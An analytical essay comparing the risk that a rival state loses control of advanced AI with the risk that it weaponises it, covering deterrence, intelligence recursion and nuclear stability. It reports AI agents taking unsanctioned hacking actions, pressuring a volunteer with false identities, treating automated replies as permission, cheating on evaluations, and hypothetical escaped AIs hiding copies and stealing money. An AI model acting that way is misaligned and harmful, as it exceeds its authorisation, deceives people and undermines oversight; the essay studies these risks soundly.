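# Rival states and advanced AI: loss of control versus deliberate weaponisation

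## The two threats and the terms needed to compare them

A government that sees a rival state come close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, faces two threats and needs to judge which to fear more. The rival may lose control of the system, which would then endanger every country, including the rival itself. Or the rival may keep control and be able to use the system as a weapon against other countries.

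In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks (an AI-safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argue that a state should fear a rival's rush for AI superiority whether the rival loses control of its AI or succeeds. Losing control would endanger the security of all states, while success would directly threaten the survival of the rival's peers. In both cases, they argue, other states have reason to threaten the project with sabotage, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

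The two threats may call for different responses. A government that mainly fears an accident has some reason to help its rival build safely, since better methods of control make an accident less likely. A government that mainly fears conquest has reason to withhold that help, because better control would make the rival's system usable as a weapon. The threat of retaliation may restrain a leader who is deciding whether to attack, but it cannot restrain a system that has already escaped its operators, and at most makes the operators more careful beforehand.

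Most writing on the subject is about the United States and China, and much of it is by Americans who worry about China. The same reasoning applies equally well to Chinese worries about the United States. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist Karl Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use an advanced system that an American laboratory had built. He raises this to explain why Beijing might leave American projects alone, but the same doubt could alarm a Chinese official who feared an accident.

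### The systems and the threats

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks, a lower threshold than superintelligence, though definitions vary. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines AGI in the common way, as systems that can perform at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) require a system that can outperform humans in every economically and strategically relevant domain, which is close to superintelligence. Mueller's definition includes a capacity for autonomous self-improvement. So when writers disagree about whether AGI will overturn the balance of power, part of the reason may be that they define it differently.

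The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI systems took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term intelligence recursion for fully autonomous AI research, in which a population of AIs designs the next generation. The term excludes AI that only assists human researchers. In their illustration, one AI does world-class research at 100 times the human pace, so 10,000 copies would supply the raw labour of a million researchers. A tenfold speed-up in progress would be enough for their argument, since it would fit a decade of AI development into a year, and they do not claim a millionfold one.

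A recursion raises both fears. It might advance beyond what the people who started it can understand, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that running one at full speed would probably lead to loss of control. It might also give the state that ran it a strategic monopoly, an advantage so large that it overturns nuclear deterrence.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside meaningful human control and its developers cannot restore that control. If a chatbot misbehaves and its maker promptly withdraws it, that is a malfunction, not loss of control. Writers emphasise different forms of the threat. Harris and colleagues describe a future system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes a machine whose objectives give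 it an incentive to resist shutdown. Hendrycks and colleagues also include a case in which no system disobeys anyone, but armies and companies come to depend so heavily on automation that switching it off is no longer a practical option.

Deliberate weaponisation is a state's intentional use, or threatened use, of AI it controls to attack, coerce or dominate others. Threats count because a state with an overwhelming weapon may get what it wants without using it. The term excludes terrorists and criminals who obtain AI, who are a serious worry but a different one from a rival government's own project.

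Weaponisation, as defined here, requires the state to control the system, so the same system cannot be both weaponised and out of control at the same time. One can still follow the other, as when an army loses control of a military system it has deployed.

### Deterrence, prevention and the security dilemma

Deterring someone means persuading them not to act, and nuclear-age strategists distinguished two main ways of doing it. Deterrence by denial makes the act look likely to fail. The US Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s, for example, aimed to intercept incoming missiles so that a nuclear attack would achieve nothing, though an impermeable shield proved unfeasible. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation that would outweigh the gains even if the act succeeded. Under mutual assured destruction, each nuclear power can devastate the other after absorbing a first strike, so neither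 gains by striking.

Mueller works out what each would require of a country that wants to protect its AI projects from attack. Denial means defences against missiles and hackers, concealment, hardened facilities, and enough spare capacity to survive any single loss. The country pays for most of this in advance, and an attacker can still look for a gap. Denial also works poorly against cheap attacks, because a cyber operation that costs almost nothing may be worth trying even when it will probably fail.

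Punishment can be the cheaper policy, especially for a country that already maintains large armed forces, but it works only if the attacker believes the threatened retaliation would come. That is doubtful when the attack is small and retaliation would hurt both sides badly. The victim also has to know whom to punish. A missile strike on a data centre leaves little doubt about its origin, but covert sabotage of a training run (the long computation that produces a model) could pass for a technical fault. Mueller adds an approach that involves no threat, reassurance and reward, in which a state offers transparency or shared technology so that rivals gain more by leaving its projects alone.

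A missile shield also illustrates the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rival less safe and provoke a response. A shield that protects one nuclear power's cities weakens the other's ability to retaliate, so the other builds more missiles to get through it. AI will probably be a hard case of this dilemma. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are intertwined and often functionally identical. A data centre that its owners regard as a commercial investment may therefore look to other states like part of an arms build-up.

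Preventive action is an attack or sabotage meant to stop a threat that may arise later. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. Pre-emptive action is an attack meant to forestall a blow the attacker believes is imminent, such as firing on enemy missiles after a warning that they are about to launch. The distinction matters legally because, as Mueller notes, pre-emptive war may be lawful but preventive war usually is not.

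Writers on AI often use "preemptive" and "preventive" loosely. Hendrycks and colleagues call a hypothetical American superintelligence project vulnerable to "preemptive attack", though a strike on an unfinished project would, strictly speaking, usually be preventive. Mueller acknowledges that his own definition of preventive attack is loose. The distinction matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, because what counts as imminent depends on which threat the attacker has in mind. An unfinished system is a distant threat if the attacker fears that the rival will one day use it as a weapon. But if the fear is that the rival will lose control during development, the next training run could itself cause the disaster, and a government that destroyed the data centre could more plausibly call its strike preemptive, though it might still be wrong about the danger.

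### Where the pairing comes from

*Defense in Depth* is an early policy document that considers the two threats together. The US State Department commissioned it from Gladstone AI, a four-person firm according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. Gladstone released it on 11 March 2024, after speaking with more than two hundred people in government, industry and research. A disclaimer on the cover states that the views are Gladstone's own. Harris and colleagues describe a growing risk to national security "from weaponization and loss of control", and their plan aims to counter catastrophic risks of both kinds. CDO Magazine's *AI Poses “Extinction Level” Threat, Needs Dedicated Agency* (2024) reported these as the plan's two primary categories of risk.

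The plan, though, focuses mainly on American systems. Thieves might steal an advanced model from a poorly secured US laboratory and weaponise it against US interests, or the same laboratories might lose control of systems they built. Harris and colleagues see competition between companies as a key driver of the danger, and they discuss an arms race between countries in the last of their five lines of effort, which covers international law and the supply chain. Applying their analysis to rival states means considering both dangers in a project that another government shelters or runs.

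In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a longer list of five problems, which Mitre presented to the Senate a month later. The first is "wonder weapons", for example a cyber capability that could disable an enemy's means of retaliation in a single strike. The second is systemic shifts in the balance of power, and the third is nonexperts building dangerous weapons with an AGI's guidance. The fourth is "artificial entities", meaning an AGI with enough autonomy and agency to count as an independent actor on the global stage, and in the extreme case a loss of control. The fifth is the instability of the race itself, in which governments may act on beliefs about a rival's AI, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

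RAND's scheme therefore lists the two threats as separate entries, with others between them. They appear closer together in a video that accompanies the testimony, in which Mitre urges the government to prepare for contingencies and gives two examples, a loss of control and a technological surprise in which China gets ahead. According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a later talk, he also stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse.

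*Superintelligence Strategy*, from March 2025, names three threats to national security: rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues sort threats by who or what does the harm, so they split what Gladstone called weaponisation between governments and terrorists. They also consider a case that was not central to Gladstone's plan, in which one state's AI project endangers its rivals whether or not that state keeps control of it.

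By August 2026, CNAS had listed new military capabilities and large-scale loss of control as two of five mechanisms through which AGI might affect competition between the United States and China. It cautions that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and this could sometimes prove unworkable. Weaponisation therefore requires a further step after the technical success that loss of control does not, though whether a loss of control would do great harm is a separate question.

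Readers can use the scheme without accepting both threats. Mueller sets aside the possibility that AI will seize military capabilities on a large scale and start wars by itself, which he thinks is unlikely and avoidable, at least in the near term. James Fearon, who contributed to the same collection, doubts the other threat, arguing that AGI would not let one state safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

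### How close the two countries are

American AI developers are months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Estimates from late 2026 are close to that average. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months and estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lag at six to seven months, or 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not learn from American models and methods as they go. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported at the end of November that the gap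 may reach nine months. Chinese press reports describe a small gap in performance. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported 2.7 percent in April, from Stanford's AI Index. Both sets of figures can be right, since a few percent on a test may take months to make up. Neither measures how near anyone is to an intelligence recursion, which matters more here. The American debate already includes both restraining automated research and exploiting it. ChinaTalk mentions limits on it as one way to slow development, while Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, lists recursive self-improvement among the ways to widen the American lead. If one country started a recursion seven months before the other, and it ran at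 the tenfold speed that Hendrycks and colleagues use as an illustration, that country would make as much progress in those months as in nearly six years at the earlier pace.

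## What it would mean for a rival to lose control of its AI

A government that began an intelligence recursion might gain years of progress in a few months, and its engineers would have only those months to keep the process under control. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two other ways of losing control that don't require such rapid progress. A country can come to depend on automated decisions it can no longer reverse, or one person can deliberately release a dangerous system.

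### Three routes to a loss of control

People can come to depend on AI through decisions that each look sensible. A firm that lets AI run its supply chain pulls ahead of a competitor that keeps human managers, so the competitor follows. Once both work at machine speed, people cannot check the decisions fast enough and need more AI to keep up, while their staff lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same to happen in armies, since a force without AI would be outmatched by one that had it. This could go badly even if nobody builds a system with the wrong goals. In a crisis, a foreign government might be bargaining with leaders who could no longer fully direct their own forces.

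One person with access to a capable model that has no safeguards is enough for a deliberate release. ChaosGPT, an early agent instructed to cause harm, achieved nothing. A stronger system instructed to survive and spread could steal money by hacking, as North Korea has stolen billions, and spend it on computing power. The person who releases the model might be an employee or a thief, so a state could lose control this way without its leaders knowingly taking any risk.

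The trouble with AI systems developing their own successors is speed. If 10,000 copies did the work of a million researchers, a tenfold speed-up would be a modest estimate, leaving plenty of room for bottlenecks such as experiments that have to wait for chips. At that pace, a year of ordinary progress would take about five weeks. If a safety team spent three months examining a system, its successors would be two and a half years of ordinary progress ahead of it by the time the team finished.

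Each generation of AIs would also design the next, so faults could accumulate. If every generation had a 95 percent chance of passing on the intended goals intact, the chance that ten in a row would do so would be about 60 percent. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, which real ones would not be, and people might catch some of them between generations. But engineers usually find such faults by trial and error, and a full-scale trial of a recursion's later stages could itself be disastrous. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore warn that there may be only one chance to get it right. They compare controlling a recursion to steering a large institution, which can drift from its mission without constant correction.

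In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the expectation that self-improvement will accelerate like this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count his paper among the strongest on the sceptical side. There are good general reasons for doubt. Research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, so a growing workforce may be needed just to keep the pace steady. AI research also depends on chips, electricity and long training runs, and a million researchers sharing the same computers will spend much of their time waiting. These doubts weaken the case for superintelligence arriving within months more than the case for a tenfold speed-up, and they don't apply to dependence or deliberate release.

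### Whether the harm would stay in one country

States have reason to care if a rival loses control of its AI, because software can spread across borders. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could copy itself over the internet like a computer virus, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They also cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world.

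An AI that needed money and computing power would have no reason to take them only from its home country. In one scenario from Hendrycks and colleagues, an escaped AI hides copies of itself in scattered data centres and steals money to pay for larger projects. In another, it takes over robots and uses them to release biological weapons, which would spread across borders.

The harm would stay local only if several conditions all held. The system would have to fail to copy itself out, or its copies would have to find no machines to run on. Foreign networks would have to keep it out. Its operators would have to notice the problem, shut the system down and warn other governments, which might mean admitting to a secret project. And nothing the system had already released, such as malicious code or a pathogen, could keep doing harm after the shutdown.

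The best reason for optimism is the hardware a frontier model needs. A computer virus is a small file that runs on an ordinary computer, whereas a frontier model is very large and needs specialised chips to run at a useful speed. Escaped copies would have a limited number of places to run, and the owners of those places could look for them. This protection would weaken if much smaller models became equally capable, or if the system could rent machines under a false name.

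Automated network defences might not stop a capable AI system that has escaped. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a hardened simulation of a company network and told AI agents to take control of its research section. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had no human defenders, so the test does not show how well alert ones would do. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than it intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably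 break into any hardened organisation.

A country that had merely grown too dependent on automation would do most of the damage to itself, unless the automation included its weapons.

### Why a capable system might seek power

Orders to spread would explain the behaviour of an agent released deliberately, but if a developer lost control of a system by accident during recursive self-improvement, nobody would have told it to take anything. The usual explanation for why it might do so anyway is an argument with four premises.

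1. Someone builds an AI that can plan and act over long periods in pursuit of goals.
2. Some of its goals differ from those its developers intended.
3. Power, resources and continued operation would help with almost any goal, so the system seeks them.
4. The system is capable enough to get them against human opposition.

Long-running agents are the easiest part of the loss-of-control scenario to accept, because developers already build them. GPT-6 Astra worked for a median of 42.6 hours on AISI's simulated network.

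Rendall and colleagues give two reasons to expect unintended goals. First, reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding results, but the reward is only a proxy for what the developers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Second, training can produce the right behaviour for the wrong reason. Many different goals would lead a system to behave well in training, but those goals could lead to different behaviour in new circumstances.

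Some writers hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is morally right and do it. Philosophers dispute whether intelligent minds would converge on the same moral views, and even a system that recognised a moral truth might not act on it. A more practical objection to fears of losing control is that cheating on a test falls well short of having a lasting goal. Present evidence shows that some unintended behaviour remains after training. It is still unclear whether that behaviour would grow into stable, unwanted goals, or whether developers could find it and train it away.

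An AI with the wrong goals could seek power without any malice towards people. Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants whose hill is on the site of a planned hydroelectric dam. An AI cannot finish its task, whatever the task is, if people switch it off, and extra money or computing power would usually help. But a system whose task ends on Friday would gain little from taking over a data centre, and it could fail at the task if the attempt got it shut down. Power-seeking is therefore most plausible in a system that has open-ended goals and little to lose if it is caught.

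A state's own project might fit that description unusually well. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to demand AI that serves their interests and expands their influence, and think governments that do not put power first will lose ground to those that do. A rival might therefore deliberately train its systems to accumulate power. If it later lost control of them, they would already be disposed to do so.

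The last premise, that people could not stop the system, often rests on analogy. Hendrycks and colleagues compare containing a superintelligence to a group of three-year-olds trying to contain an adult. The comparison assumes that the more intelligent side would win, but people would start with control of the electricity, the chips and the buildings. Rendall and colleagues reply that people would have to use those advantages before the system became superintelligent, and that a system with the wrong goals would have reason to hide those goals until then. Experts disagree about whether developers would notice in time. James Fearon, the sceptic about disarming strikes, also asks how anyone can usefully define something that by hypothesis people cannot yet conceive. Rendall and colleagues point out that viruses were once hard to conceive of too, but were still dangerous. This is a fair answer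 to the charge that the threat is meaningless, but it does not help estimate how likely the threat is.

Because all four premises have to hold, modest disagreements about each one produce large disagreements about the conclusion. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the conclusion a 41 percent chance. At 50 percent for each premise, that falls to 6 percent. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and they cover only one system. Each additional system that someone builds adds to the risk. After reviewing the evidence in 2023, the researcher Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that the existential risk was large or that there was none.

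AI researchers were also divided when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. As Rendall and colleagues report, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, whether or not it was superintelligent. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Respondents gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. The survey predates the agents of 2026, and many people have since shortened their estimates for AGI to within a decade. The question about power-seeking also doesn't measure expectations of loss of control, since developers might notice a power-seeking system and contain it.

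### What tests of present systems have found

At the end of 2025, the public evidence was fairly reassuring. AISI's first trends report described early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and none of the models it tested behaved harmfully or spontaneously, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

By August 2026 AISI was reporting an incident of its own. It had tested the hacking ability of seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer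 refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

Those figures imply that about one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. It would be wrong to treat either as a general failure rate, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

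The test conditions also made trouble more likely. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe no legitimate solution existed. OpenAI notes that the instructions named several systems as out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described the episode as AISI accidentally attacking other companies while testing models without their safety filters, which suggests that the operators were careless with a powerful tool.

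Carelessness explains much of the incident, but some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. These agents pursued an ordinary goal by harmful means, which is how trouble starts according to the power-seeking argument. The incident offers much less support for the rest of that argument, because the agents were trying to finish the challenge they had been given and none tried to break out of its test environment.

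In September AISI published results from a test run entirely in simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on outside software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated.

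The newest model had the highest rate, which is worrying, though three models from one company are a small sample. AISI had again switched off the safeguards, and *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. To find out how common the problem is across models, AISI also built a set of 100 varied scenarios, which *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes. Each scenario gives a model a security challenge and records whether the model attacks people unconnected to the challenge.

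Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts from its records for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during tests, and published the results. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. In all four, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue. OpenAI's agents have also broken into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face and an Australian Medicare statistics portal.

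OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating measures the model's ability, not how likely it is to use that ability unasked. On that subject, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in every setting.

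One reason for the warning is that models can often tell when they are being tested. AISI calls this the main limitation of its September results. It could bias the results in either direction, since a model might attack freely because it thinks the targets aren't real, or behave better because it thinks it is being watched.

Today's tests work because testers can mostly follow what a model has done, and because people such as the software volunteer can still catch it. A superintelligent system might leave nothing for them to notice, though developers may learn to remove today's faults long before one exists. The tests do show that leading companies cannot yet guarantee that their agents will stay within bounds, which is a reason to doubt anyone who promises to control something far more capable.

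### Whether a rival is likelier to fail

A government that accepts all this may still believe that only its rival's project is unsafe, usually because of haste and secrecy, but the same concerns apply to its own project if it races in secret. Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so the least careful competitor may finish first. They cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A race also leaves less time for safety research, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to debate the risks.

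A country trying to close a gap of several months has a reason to skip tests, but it can also read about the leader's accidents before it has a comparable system of its own. AISI found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so the follower is getting less warning.

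In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use part of its advantage to work on safety. The lead would help only if Washington chose to use it that way, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and behaviour. If they are right, haste may be a bigger problem in the United States than in China.

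The record of known accidents is also lopsided. Every incident described here involved an American model, and the public knows about them largely because American companies and a British institute chose to publish. A Chinese laboratory that reports no accidents could have good control, have weaker systems or be concealing accidents, and an American official would struggle to tell which. A Chinese official reading the 2026 reports would therefore have better-documented reasons to fear an accident in the United States than an American official has to fear one in China.

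## What it would mean for a rival to weaponise its AI

If a rival keeps control of its AI, other countries need to know what the rival could do to them while they still have nuclear weapons. Destroying or blocking another country's nuclear forces is much harder than winning conventional wars, and would change far more.

Subnuclear dominance is a large military advantage that leaves a rival's nuclear deterrent intact. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if China had this advantage, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory. But it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, so it would lose much of its influence abroad. A strategic monopoly would remove the nuclear deterrent as well. The state that held the monopoly could demand tribute or annex territory, and other countries could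 not deter it.

### Which weapons would give which advantage

Better drones and faster targeting would mostly help a state win conventional wars. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives the example of Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He thinks AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Once both sides have the technology, he expects it to favour the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground under fire. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also suggests that AI would not make breakthroughs easy. An AI that could simulate a battle accurately might show an attacker how to get through a prepared defence with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy.

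Cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals also fall short of a strategic monopoly, however much damage they do, because the victim keeps its missiles.

Tracking submarines and mobile launchers is more threatening, since those weapons survive by staying hidden. Tracking alone would not be enough for a successful first strike, because the attacker would also have to destroy silo-based missiles before they launched. A missile defence that a full attack would overwhelm might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike, so tracking and missile defence are much more dangerous together.

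An attacker might also deceive or disable the systems that carry warnings and launch orders. Fearon points out that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems came back.

A state with a monopoly might never need to attack, since other governments would know it could win. Threats would work less well for a state with only subnuclear dominance. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, yet American superiority has not persuaded it to stop developing nuclear weapons.

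The rival's own citizens might suffer first. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior figures in national security, many of whom feared that authoritarian governments would use AI for pervasive surveillance and to suppress dissent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to obey, but a workforce of AIs loyal to one leader would not refuse. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States faces this danger as well as China, because a superintelligence powerful enough to dominate other countries would also give whoever controlled it enormous power at home, and could end American liberal democracy. If a leader with that power at home also had a strategic monopoly, neither a revolt nor a foreign army would be likely to end the regime.

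### Getting ahead and staying there

The argument that superintelligence leads to domination has five steps: one state builds it first, the state keeps its lead, it turns the new research into deployed weapons, those weapons defeat nuclear retaliation, and the state's leaders choose to use the advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, similar ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release and helped produce the Biden administration's effort to slow China by restricting its access to chips.

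It is unclear whether being the first to build superintelligence would matter for long. Katzke and Futerman argue that the lead would be decisive only if military capability jumped very quickly. If it rose gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity, as countries did during the Industrial Revolution. They could also interfere with the leader's project before it was finished.

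RAND describes a disagreement among experts about whether AGI would differ from earlier general-purpose technologies. Some think a first mover's gains would be temporary, while others think they would compound and put a lasting limit on the rival's ability to compete. An intelligence recursion is the obvious way this could happen, because the leader would be using its best AIs to build better ones while the follower was still working at the old pace.

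Espionage would shorten the lead, so a country cannot count on a long one unless it can keep its models secret. Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, steal what they learned, and try to put it to better use. Theft would help even during a recursion. If the leader were progressing at ten times the ordinary pace, a rival with a stolen copy that was five weeks old would be about a year of ordinary progress behind. A rival that stole nothing and started seven months late would be nearly six years behind. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, so America's advantage in computing power would matter.

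### Turning research into weapons

Even if a superintelligent system could design an excellent weapon in an afternoon, the army would still have to wait for a factory to build it. Fearon stresses that turning a good idea into a working military capability takes many small decisions. Engineers have to design production lines, officials have to settle disputes over money and priorities, and soldiers have to learn new ways of fighting. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, also thinks that AI's effect on armed forces will depend mainly on how well they absorb it.

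Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the best case that production could become much cheaper anyway. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, even without progress in robotics. His evidence comes partly from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration another 21 to 22 percent. Most of that pays for people to think, write and calculate, which AI might do instead.

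These figures don't quite support a tenfold cut in costs. If research and administration became free, the companies would still have to pay for production, which makes up the remaining 31 to 51 percent, so total costs would fall by between half and two-thirds. A tenfold cut would also require production to become 70 to 80 percent cheaper. Pimpale argues that production includes a lot of office work, as does the price of bought-in parts. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its physical components may cost only a few thousand. He expects even larger savings on military products because of their paperwork and security rules. A big reduction is therefore plausible, but a tenfold one is at the optimistic end.

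Slow procurement is a problem for the defender as well. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster, so that the next decade brought a century of progress. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines made its first deployment, detection technology would be fifty years ahead of what the submarine's designers would have expected by the end of its service life. A navy that took ten years to respond could lose the ability to hide its submarines, even if good countermeasures existed on paper.

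CNAS's analysis of AGI focuses on how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence. Considering losses as well as gains is useful because a government could win the technical race and still end up weaker if its army never integrated the technology or the system escaped its control.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Much of the case for fearing a strategic monopoly depends on AI being able to defeat nuclear retaliation. Fearon thinks it almost certainly could not. He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons are revolutionary because they can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. So a nuclear-armed country can be far weaker in tanks, ships and money and still be too dangerous to invade. To change this, AI would have to enable either a first strike that disarmed the enemy or a nearly perfect defence against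 whatever the enemy launched.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Even one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target. An attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons would destroy all of them only 37 percent of the time. The chances might not be independent, since a breakthrough in detecting submarines could expose the whole fleet at once, but then a single wrong assumption could also ruin the whole attack.

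The defender could also build decoys, which Fearon thinks would make the attacker's job arbitrarily harder. He relies on work by Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be computationally intractable, however good the computer. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy ships. To protect against hackers, a country could disconnect its nuclear systems from outside networks more rigorously and check launch orders against random codes printed on paper.

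Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve. An attacker can use missiles that change course unpredictably and surround them with decoys. It can also avoid missiles entirely. Russia developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it was worried about American missile defences. An attacker could also hide small nuclear devices on the seabed or smuggle them into an enemy's country, as criminals already do with large amounts of drugs.

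Fearon knows that someone can always imagine a more powerful AI. He says that if his opponents may assume any capability that physics allows, the only policy that makes sense is trying to destroy all work on AI everywhere. He therefore looks for limits that would apply to any intelligence. An AI cannot predict a general's plan of attack if the general chooses it by tossing a coin in a private room. It also cannot reliably forecast the outcome of a war that depends on countless events it has no information about. He accepts that an AI able to control the minds of a country's leaders or missile crews would defeat his countermeasures, but he finds such an AI fanciful.

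Goldstein and Salib agree that nuclear arsenals might be hard to neutralise, in part because the technology is so old. The first bombs contained no computers, and today's weapons are not connected to a network a hacker could enter. They are less confident than Fearon, though. They think the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underestimate how much it could change, and the second most common is to assume that it could do anything.

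The best reply to Fearon is that most of his countermeasures rely on technology that people already understand. A strategist in 1925 could have given excellent reasons, based on the explosives of the day, why no single bomb would ever destroy a city. A century of research compressed into ten years might produce a new way of finding submarines, and coin tosses would not help a submarine that the enemy could see. Fearon's conclusion is therefore not certain, but this gives us little reason to believe the opposite, because unknown discoveries could help the defender just as easily and we cannot tell how likely any particular breakthrough is.

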